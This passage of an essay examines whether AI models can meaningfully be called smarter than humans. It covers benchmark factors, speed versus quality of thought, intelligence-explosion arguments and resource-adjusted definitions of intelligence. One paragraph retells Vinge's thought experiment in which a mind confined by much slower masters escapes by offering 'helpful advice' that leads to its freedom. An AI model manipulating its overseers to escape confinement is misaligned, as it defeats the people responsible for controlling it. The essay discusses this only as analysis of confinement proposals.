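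Krakauer also thinks that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance, and when Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90%. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows little sign of a collapse.

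The reason the factor exists is less clear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, a school that hires better teachers in every subject will see marks in French and mathematics rise together, although neither subject has helped the other.

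Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in a second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* partly favours another possible explanation, that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

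A single number is useful whatever the explanation. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work from their scores on the others. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score and also finds that this score predicts benchmark results well. But it notes that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images, so their ranking depends on the task.

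However, none of these common factors includes humans. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on a science exam, and 25, 55 and 85 on a set of visual puzzles. One number per model describes these scores almost perfectly. Now suppose a person scores 30 on the exam, well below the middle model, and 98 on the puzzles, above the best model. The strong correlation among the models doesn't help rank the person against them. The evidence from benchmarks therefore supports comparing AI models with one another, including older models with newer ones, much better than it supports calling a model "smarter than human".

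A defender of a common scale could say that humans and machines share something that underlies their test scores. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this position intelligence realism. Realists hold that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims. The paper counts universal intelligence as a realist idea.

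One test case is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of direction and distance. This works in a flat desert but would fail badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem of planning a route. A pluralist answers that the "same problem" exists only in the mind of the scientist who compares them.

The realist reply seems reasonable for many practical tasks, since an ant and a person can both need to get home and fail to arrive. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that lets a species survive is intelligent in its own way, almost everything alive is intelligent and the word stops being useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by keeping one meaning of intelligence for all systems while denying that it yields one ranking.

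Realism alone is not enough to establish the ranking, either. Oldenburg and colleagues note that even if an ideal form of intelligence exists, different systems might be best under different resource limits, and they need not all fall on a single scale.

### Which tasks and which humans

Someone who calls a machine superhuman has to say how many tasks it must win and which humans it must beat. If it only has to win on average, the tasks need weights, which raises the difficulties described above. Requiring it to win at every task avoids weights, but then a single failure disqualifies a machine that is better at everything else. The same standard implies that no human is smarter than a pocket calculator, because calculators do long division better than anyone.

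Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains of interest" allows for a few failures, but whether a machine meets it depends on how one divides up the domains. Suppose a machine beats people at nine kinds of office work and loses at "seeing", so it wins 90% of the domains. If somebody splits seeing into counting objects, reading signs, judging distances and six other skills, and the machine loses at each, it wins only 50%. Because the standard covers only domains "of interest", people can also drop the ones they don't care about, in effect giving them a weight of zero. A bank might drop judging distances, which a maker of self-driving cars would need to include.

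The ranking depends just as much on which humans the machine is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a standard for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. As Krakauer describes the standard, the machine must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction and associative memory. A list based on human abilities suits that comparison, but it can't measure abilities that people lack.

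Good required surpassing the best person at each activity. This is much harder than surpassing any one person, because no human could do it. The best mathematician would be worse at translating than the best translator and worse at surgery than the best surgeon.

In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom goes further and describes a machine that reaches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a level well beyond that point. It is hard to say how to test for this, since humanity has never put its whole effort into one problem.

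### The models of late 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described the result that month. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number calculated from any square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

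On December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

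Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle either problem. Machines did better on both than the best experts, and arguably better than all of humanity, though only a tiny fraction of people had ever tried.

The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of very easy questions. They gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).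 Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Requiring repeated success also lowers scores. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only about 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, and although a majority of people can answer these questions, that doesn't mean they would answer them correctly every time. Still, the models' failures would surprise anyone who had only heard about the proofs.

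In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it sets for its employees. A high score on a common scale for AI models was therefore not enough to match a human professional at this one organization.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a looser standard, which is that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, though this is one experienced user's impression. Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced a website that Mollick estimated would have taken people months. The first version was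 accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them itself. Mollick finds that the remaining gaps have more to do with taste and judgement than with simple errors.

Whether these models are smarter than humans depends on the standard. They are not better than a typical person at every task, as the coffee mugs show. Averaged over tasks people do at a computer, they probably are better, because a typical person can't write software, translate Japanese or prove theorems at all, and only an unusual weighting of the tasks would offset that. They have beaten the best experts at some problems in mathematics but fall short of competent employees at research work. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether they are better at "nearly all tasks", since a slightly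 different list of tasks could turn Mollick's "almost" into a yes or a no.

The proofs and the easy questions also require different kinds of success. A theorem has to be proved only once, so a system can fail a thousand times and still succeed if a proof checker accepts the next attempt. Software that reads invoices all day has to be right nearly every time, often with nobody checking. On the easy questions, the top five models had a perfect score when one success per family was enough. Legg and Hutter's measure uses expected success, so it would reflect something closer to the 96% to 98% from single attempts.

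## How speed relates to intelligence

A fast machine can make more attempts to prove a theorem than a slow one in the same amount of time, so speed and success are harder to separate than the phrase "faster or more successfully" suggests. The phrase could mean that the smarter agent reaches the same level of success sooner, succeeds more often in the same amount of time, or does either.

Suppose a machine solves 60% of a set of tasks within a minute each and solves no more however long it runs. A person solves 40% of the same tasks when given an hour for each, and 90% when given eight hours. The machine therefore does better with a one-hour deadline, and the person does better with an eight-hour one. If the person's success rate rises steadily between those deadlines, the two solve the same share of tasks at 3 hours and 48 minutes.

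Comparing the times needed for equal success doesn't produce a single winner either. The machine reaches 40% within a minute and the person needs an hour, but only the person ever reaches 90%. If either kind of advantage is enough, each is smarter than the other, so this comparison can't rank them. The loosest and most natural reading therefore needs a deadline or a required level of success to mean anything definite.

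The right deadline depends on the work, since an emergency dispatcher has seconds to act and an architect has months. The number of tasks also matters. In eight hours the machine can attempt 480 tasks and solve about 288, while the person, spending an hour on each of eight tasks, solves about three. An office with hundreds of routine letters to answer would choose the machine, but a town that needs one safe bridge would choose the person. The "time horizons" that forecasters quote for AI systems measure how long a task takes a skilled human, not how long it takes the machine, so they can't serve as the deadline. Time is also only one of the resources an agent can use, along with money and tools.

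### When speed buys success

A fast machine can use the time it saves to try again. If each try independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that three tries all fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one succeeds 93.6% of the time. If something can reliably pick out the right answer, the machine now does better in three minutes than the person does in eight hours.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which "60% of tasks" doesn't guarantee. The machine might solve the same 60% every time, in which case a thousand tries are no better than one. There are also intermediate cases. If the machine always solves half the tasks and has a 20% chance on each of the others per try, it still averages 60% on a single try, but three tries raise that only to 74.4%.

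The calculation also depends on the checker. Without one, there is no way to tell which of the machine's three answers is right, and picking at random leaves its success rate at 60%. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer raises that to 64.8%. But if the machine is right only 40% of the time on a question, voting lowers its chances to 35.2%, because the majority is usually wrong. A mediocre checker does better than no checker but worse than a perfect one. If it passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the machine hands in the first answer that passes, three tries succeed 83.4% of the time.

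Speed helps so much in mathematics partly because mathematics has excellent ways to check results, which many other kinds of work lack. Running Claude Fable 5.2 ten times faster would have shortened the time it spent correcting Mollick's literature course, but the faults would still have been there until Mollick complained.

Extra time can also be spent on one longer attempt instead of more attempts. Hutter notes that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the more computing they can do. Some eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems such as search and planning, but on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, their answers stop improving before they reach the best.

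Even in games the value of speed varies. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a small computer can learn, so a faster computer can't play it any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line to the end of the game, but no physically possible computer could finish that search. A faster chess computer gets through more of it, so it usually plays better. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) finds it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. His reasons are that recognising patterns requires a good way to index and retrieve memories, and that anyone can get more raw speed by running processors in parallel. That seems right for noughts and crosses and for much of pattern recognition. How well a computer plays chess depends partly on its search method, but the same method plays worse on a slower machine.

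### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

To isolate the effect of speed, Hutter imagines a society of software people, perhaps copies of human minds, who live in a simulated world. He calls them "insiders" and calls the humans watching from the real world "outsiders". The computers running the simulation keep getting more powerful, and the result depends on how the extra power is used.

Suppose the insiders and their surroundings speed up by the same factor. The insiders notice no change, because their thoughts and their clocks run faster together. If the factor is 1,000, the insiders' day takes about 86 seconds of real time but still feels like a day. Insiders watching the real world would see it slow down, and its people would seem slower but, as he puts it, "not dumber".

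For a while, the outsiders can record what the insiders do and replay it in slow motion, though one day's recording would take 1,000 days to watch. Later their equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only crude properties, such as the system's statistics or heat. The insiders have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would connect any of this with intelligence.

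Suppose instead that only the surroundings speed up. This is equivalent to slowing the agent down, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent less intelligent. If a doctor gets one test result an hour and the laboratory starts working ten times faster, the doctor's decisions are better informed because ten results arrive each hour, but the doctor has only six minutes to think about each one. Hutter gives the example of a worker with very slow colleagues, who would get more done if they sped up. He expects a limit, because an agent with fixed computing power can use only so much information, even if it has instant access to everything.

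If the doctor alone speeds up, they get ten hours of thought per result instead of one, so they can reconsider every diagnosis and look for mistakes. Hutter calls this reflectiveness a key aspect of intelligence and thinks it should lead to better decisions. This benefit may also have a limit, though he is less sure of it. If two diseases produce the same test result, the doctor can't work out which one the patient has by thinking longer about that result.

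The effect of speed also depends on how time is measured. Per hour of real time, a faster doctor does more reasoning and a faster laboratory provides more information, so both are improvements. Per hour of the doctor's own experience, each involves a tradeoff, because a faster laboratory leaves less time to think about each result, while a faster doctor has fewer results to think about. The doctor and the hospital manager, who pays for results by calendar time, may therefore disagree about whether speed makes an agent more intelligent.

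### Two programs with identical behaviour

Hutter then turns from faster machines to more efficient software. If two programs give the same output for every input, is the faster one more intelligent?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to two programs that choose the same actions at different speeds, because only the choices count. The environment in the formula waits for each action, however long it takes, but real environments often don't. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres while one program takes a tenth of a second to decide to brake, and about 139 metres while another takes ten seconds to reach the same decision. The two programs behave differently on the road because the timing of an action is part of the behaviour.

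In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. This is consistent, but it has an odd consequence for very slow minds. A human mind running a million times slower than usual would be exactly as intelligent as before, although it would need nearly two years to think of a reply that now takes a minute. Most people would hesitate to call such a mind intelligent, and the goal-achievement definition supports them, because the mind would fail at almost every goal that has a deadline.

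It is also hard in practice to increase speed with "no other relevant change". A chess program that stops searching after a million positions will play exactly the same moves on a computer ten times faster, in a tenth of the time, so it gains only speed. If the program is set to stop after ten seconds instead, the faster computer lets it search further, and it plays different and usually better moves. Whether the same hardware improvement counts as speed or as skill therefore depends on the setting.

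Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". He adds that if most progress in AI has come from faster hardware, speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and humans are truly intelligent, then human-level AI might still be far away, though he calls this a lot of ifs. The argument is less worrying now than it was in 2012, because machines have since solved famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who sees only speed in those results has to explain why the same work counts as intelligence when a mathematician does it slowly.

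### Fast dogs and better minds

The best-known argument that speed isn't enough is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, which he finds hard to describe.

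Hutter makes the same comparison with actual animals. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms. Neither difference is just one of speed, although nobody can say exactly what else is involved.

Bostrom's later distinction between speed and quality superintelligence is close to Vinge's. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the second as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The second definition still sets a minimum speed, so a mind with far deeper insight than any human's wouldn't qualify if it took a century over each thought.

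Speed is also easier to measure than quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but that it isn't obvious what multiplying quality of thought by ten would mean. People who predict how fast machines will improve therefore have a convenient number for speed and nothing comparable for quality, which makes it tempting to use speed as a proxy for quality.

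In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet discussion, Bostrom (1997) argued that the line between speed and intelligence could blur. He started from the result in computing theory that anyone who can follow simple written instructions can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time, patience and scrap paper. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could run it by hand, and a person sped up enough could run it at a useful rate.

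Dogs could also do it under his recipe, which trains twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights. The basic steps of a computation require nothing more. An enormous computer then runs copies of the poodles' brains at high speed. The instructions are written out for the dogs, so they don't need to remember anything. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output at each step is whatever most of the twenty choose, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the instructions describe a general algorithm for intelligence, or simulate the brain of a human genius, the dogs together perform feats of genius.

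The poodle example is a joke with a serious point, but it doesn't refute Vinge. The poodles do the job of a computer chip, and none of them understands the problem they solve together. The genius is in the instructions, which somebody else had to write. Vinge allowed for something similar when he remarked that a dog's mind might produce different results if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

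The human case is less clear, because people can write their own instructions. Bostrom guessed that a universal algorithm for intelligence might be simple enough for a person to memorise. Hal Finney, quoted in Hara Ra's *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), had argued in an earlier debate that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. Both could be right, because Finney was talking about a person thinking in their own way and Bostrom about a person carrying out a program.

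An average person who wanted to become a genius by Bostrom's method would first have to find the right program. Trying every program only 100 bits long would mean testing about 10³⁰ candidates, which would take about 40 million billion years at a million per second. The right program would probably be much longer than 100 bits. A fast agent could in principle solve hard problems by blind search, but in practice it also needs some idea of where to look.

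### The speed explosion

One argument for a runaway rise in machine ability relies only on speed. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Yudkowsky gave it in a 1996 article called *Staring at the Singularity*. Yudkowsky begins with the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years, then asks what happens when the researchers who design the computers are themselves programs.

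If two years of research produce a doubling, then machines as capable as human researchers will take two years over the first one. They now run twice as fast, so they do their next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The sum has infinitely many terms but never exceeds four years. After n doublings the machines are 2ⁿ times faster, and 4/2ⁿ years remain.

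| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Time left before the four-year point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | about 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million times | about 2 minutes |

Hutter observes that Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) would in this way predict its own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

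The argument relies on several premises besides the arrival of human-level machines, including that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each took 50% more work than the last, the intervals would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work, every doubling would last two calendar years and nothing would accelerate. The historical trend is only a limited guide to how much work a doubling takes, because the people who kept it going had better computers to help them every year, so their work was not human thought alone.

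Another premise is that only thinking takes time. New chips also need factories, and Hutter notes that robots will have to make the hardware. Suppose that building and testing adds three months to every doubling, however fast the designers think. The first three doublings then arrive after 2.25, 3.5 and 4.25 years, and no doubling takes less than three months. Speed could still grow nearly sixteenfold a year, but it would never become infinite in a finite time.

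The last premise is that nothing in physics stops the process. Hutter and Chalmers both think the laws of physics probably rule out an infinite increase. Neither finds this very reassuring, because present computers are very far from the physical limits, and even a process that stopped after twenty doublings would produce a millionfold increase.

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", and according to Chalmers, he no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes historical evidence against tying progress too closely to processor speed. One contributor points out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the speed of human brains stayed the same. Progress can therefore accelerate without faster thinking, though the discussion acknowledges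 that faster thinking might still make a difference.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is about speed, and Hutter denies that a speed explosion is necessarily an intelligence explosion. He does expect dramatic change. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, lists him among only four of the 26 contributors to a symposium who wholeheartedly expected a singularity. But if the whole simulated world speeds up, the insiders experience progress at a normal pace, with an endless future packed into a few years of real time, while the outsiders see activity that they can't follow. Hutter asks in what sense there has been an explosion of intelligence if neither group observes one.

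The comparison relies too much on what people notice. A dog can't tell how much more intelligent its owner is than a wolf, but the difference still exists. The insiders could also test themselves by taking an exam on the first day and again after twenty doublings, with the time limit measured on their own clocks. Their scores will stay the same if they have only become faster, and rise if they have also found better ways to think. Outsiders who timed the same exam on their own clock would see scores rise in both cases, because the insiders would have about a million times longer for each question. Hutter's distinction therefore survives, but it depends on whose clock sets the time limit, not on whether anyone notices.

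Speed and intelligence could also rise together. Chalmers calls a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion logically independent but thinks they combine well. In his example, each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations the machines are about 1,000 times faster and 2.6 times more intelligent, and both figures pass every limit within four calendar years. Without the gain in speed, the first ten generations alone would take twenty calendar years. Faster machines reach a given level of intelligence sooner, but the level comes from the 10% gain per generation, and the argument for a speed explosion gives no reason to expect that gain.

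### When speed is as good as intelligence

People who worry about powerful machines can reply that the distinction hardly matters in practice. Vinge gives the best example, although he doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years to think, even a prisoner with an ordinary human mind could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Each minute the masters spent considering it would give the prisoner nearly two more years to prepare.

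Less extreme speeds would be impressive too. If someone sent a question in the evening to a human-level mind running 10,000 times faster than normal and read the answer eight hours later, they would get the product of about nine years' thought. They may be unable to tell it from the work of a genius. The hardware might permit such speeds, since *Superintelligence 5* reports that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. It also reports Bostrom's view that speed and quality superintelligences can do different things directly but the same things eventually, because either could build the other. A fast mind could use its extra time to work out how to build a better one.

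This reply is convincing for problems that a person could solve by thinking long enough. Those include most programming, legal argument and planning, and probably much of AI research. The reply fails for the dog, which could not reach the answer in any amount of time, and it would fail for people too if Finney was right about relativity. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence imagined merely fast minds, and he thought strong superhumanity was a better guide to what would follow.

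The reply is also weaker where the agent has to wait for physical processes. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a six-month drug trial as half a million years. Even a message sent to the other side of the Earth and back at the speed of light would seem to take a day and a half. The mind could use the time to analyse the existing evidence more thoroughly than anyone has, and perhaps to design a shorter trial, but if the evidence doesn't show whether the drug is safe, the mind would have to wait for the patients' results.

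## Whether money, tools and organisations count as intelligence

How well a mind achieves its goals depends on more than its thinking. It may have to wait for the results of a drug trial, or lack money, laboratories or staff. Anyone who has these resources can achieve more goals, and Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, saw this as an objection to the goal-achievement definition. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, he imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would make him far better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent.

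Muehlhauser's proposed fix is to divide the agent's optimization power (how far it moves outcomes up its own preference ranking) by the resources it used. This is his version of Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization". MIRI adopted the same ratio as a working definition but admitted it was imprecise.

### Dividing by resources

A numerical example shows how the ratio fails. Suppose that before the gift, someone spends $1,000 on a village festival, a result worth 10 bits of optimization power. After the gift, they spend the whole $10 billion and achieve something worth 20 bits. Their optimization power has doubled, but their bits per dollar have fallen from 0.01 to 0.000000002. The gift should have made no difference to their intelligence, but by this measure it has made them five million times less intelligent.

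The fall is so steep partly because bits are a logarithmic measure and dollars are not. An agent that tries outcomes at random needs two tries on average to get a 1-bit result, and about a million to get a 20-bit result. Its method is the same both times, but its score drops from 0.5 bits per try to about 0.00002. Counting bits instead of successes rewards ambitious goals, but dividing by resources takes away much of that advantage.

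Yudkowsky gives a similar case in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both have the same ratio of bits to steps. But an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so a mind that can find it with only twice the steps is probably much better designed. The economist Robin Hanson had told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky concedes that the division is "handwaving". He offered it as a reminder to pay attention to resources, not as a formula.

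A weak agent that uses few resources can easily outscore a powerful one that uses many. For example, a household robot might achieve 5 bits on each of a hundred chores, using one unit of energy per chore, while a person achieves 20 bits on each, using 100 units per chore. The robot gets 5 bits per unit and the person gets 0.2, so the robot counts as 25 times as intelligent, although the person does every chore better.

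A reader of Yudkowsky's post found a more extreme case, the task of producing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so a program of a few lines achieves 9,999,999 bits with almost no resources. Producing a pleasant song as a sound file of the same length takes far more work but achieves fewer bits, because many more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the real work was inventing the short program, which people do so easily that they don't notice it. An agent that could only submit whole strings and be told "good" or "bad" would find the repeated digit harder than the song. This is a fair defence of counting bits, but it doesn't fix the ratio of bits to resources, because the program still uses almost no resources. Only the requirement to succeed in many fields rules the program out, and the household robot meets that requirement.

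It works better to give both agents the same resources and compare their results than to divide each agent's results by the resources it used. Yudkowsky included resources in the definition so that natural selection wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution has produced remarkable designs, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, about 10⁴⁴ experiments. He is confident that engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce far better ones. Comparing them on equal terms is enough to make that judgement. Equal terms also give proper credit for making money. Someone who turns $1,000 into ten billion dollars has shown an ability that someone given the ten billion hasn't, but dividing by resources lowers both their scores once they spend it.

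The drawback of this approach is that it ranks agents without measuring how far apart they are, and the ranking may change with the allowance of resources. Another reader of the post doubted that a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better, since it might be overwhelmed. A machine that could use the extra memory might lose to a person when the allowance is small and win when it is large. The reader suggested that the measure should include the ability to use more resources.

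MIRI also mentions subtracting a penalty for resources instead of dividing by them. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per unit of energy, the person in the example scores 19 and the robot 4.99, which seems right. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per unit, the person scores 0 and the robot 4.8. Which of them counts as smarter therefore depends on how many bits a unit of energy is worth, and somebody has to choose that number.

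### Which resources count, and at what price

Money, time, electricity, computer memory and assistants are all resources, but it isn't obvious what else counts. One reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed that a resource is anything that could serve several goals but, once spent on one, is unavailable for the others. By this definition, an hour of computing is a resource but the multiplication table is not. Using the table doesn't use it up, yet knowing it makes much arithmetic easier.

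Hanson suggested borrowing economists' production function, which gives the output of a process for every combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves for any amount of flour, oven space and labour. One could then ask how much output rises when one input increases and the rest stay the same, and compare two minds by how much more each achieves with an extra hour or processor. Yudkowsky replied that this still involves dividing output by input, but using the extra amounts of each.

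His more serious objection is that thought doesn't come in interchangeable units. A second copy of a file adds little to the first. If a writer draws on a thousand different memories to produce one essay, there is no obvious way to count how much the writer has used or made.

Economists usually compare unlike things by their market prices. Suppose two systems produce the same report. System A uses 100 hours of computing and one hour of human help, and system B uses 10 hours of computing and four of help. If computing costs $1 an hour and help costs $20, A spends $120 and B spends $90, so B is more efficient. If the price of computing drops to 10 cents, A spends $30 and B spends $81. A is now more efficient only because computing got cheaper, which is a good reason to buy A but a strange reason to call it smarter. Yudkowsky adds that prices are only as sensible as the people who set them,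 and that we can't use them to measure how smart a whole economy is, since the economy produces the prices.

He also considers valuing resources by the agent's own trade-offs. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that a well-designed AI would spread its resources so that moving a little from one task to another brought no gain, and its trade-offs would then show what each resource is worth to it. But an outsider who sees a mind treat one unit of memory as equal to two units of processing can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using processors.

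These difficulties are small when comparing two programs on the same computer, but much larger when comparing a person, who needs food and about twenty years of upbringing, with a machine that needs electricity and an expensive period of training.

### Efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet avoids most of the pricing problem by counting only one resource, information. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it by writing their own knowledge into the system or training it on unlimited data. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things. The same inference fails for a chess program because its play reflects the intelligence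 of its engineers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the tester cares about the task. The other terms use program length, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured against the length of the solution. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the best answer to the training examples supplies, so the system has to come up with it.

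Suppose three systems all reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1. For the first two, the generalization difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. The first needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The third had the complete solution built in, which leaves nothing to generalise, so its difficulty is 0 and it scores 0 despite performing just as well.

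Repetition counts against a system only if the system needs it. If one pupil understands a method after ten lessons and a classmate needs a hundred, the formula counts only ten lessons against the quick pupil, even if both sit through all hundred.

Chollet's measure deals well with ten billion dollars spent on training data or on experts who write rules, because that spending increases the denominator and the resulting skill earns little credit. But the fraction doesn't include computing. Chollet says others could add efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out because he thinks information efficiency is the most useful guide for research. A rich owner can therefore still buy a higher score by spending on chips instead of data. A system that uses a million dollars' worth of electricity to learn a puzzle from two examples scores higher than a child who needs three.

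*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began, puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts how many actions they take to finish each level. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the count includes the actions needed to discover them. The scorer divides a human baseline by the system's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, predicted that the test would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

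The test can compare learners up to about the human level, but its scoring would barely distinguish a slightly superhuman learner from a vastly superhuman one. A system that finishes in 10 actions is twice as efficient as the baseline, which would give a squared score of 400%, but the scoring caps each level at 115% and each environment at 100%.

It is doubtful that learning efficiency is what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet offers the definition as a useful target for research, without claiming that it captures the whole notion, and says that many other definitions may be valid.

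Defining intelligence as learning efficiency leaves out what a system can already do, which matters for predicting an intelligence explosion. A machine that had learned chip design inefficiently, from every textbook and blueprint in existence, might still design better chips than any person. But research often involves questions with no examples to learn from, and a machine that needs millions of examples would get stuck on those questions. Learning efficiency is probably a good guide to how a system will cope with new problems, but not to what it can already do.

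### Whether wealth belongs to the agent

Legg and Hutter answer the money objection differently. Their formula measures an agent's performance across every computable environment, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions to each one. Ten billion dollars in a bank account is a fact about one environment. In every other environment, the agent starts with whatever that environment provides, so being given the money does not change its universal intelligence.

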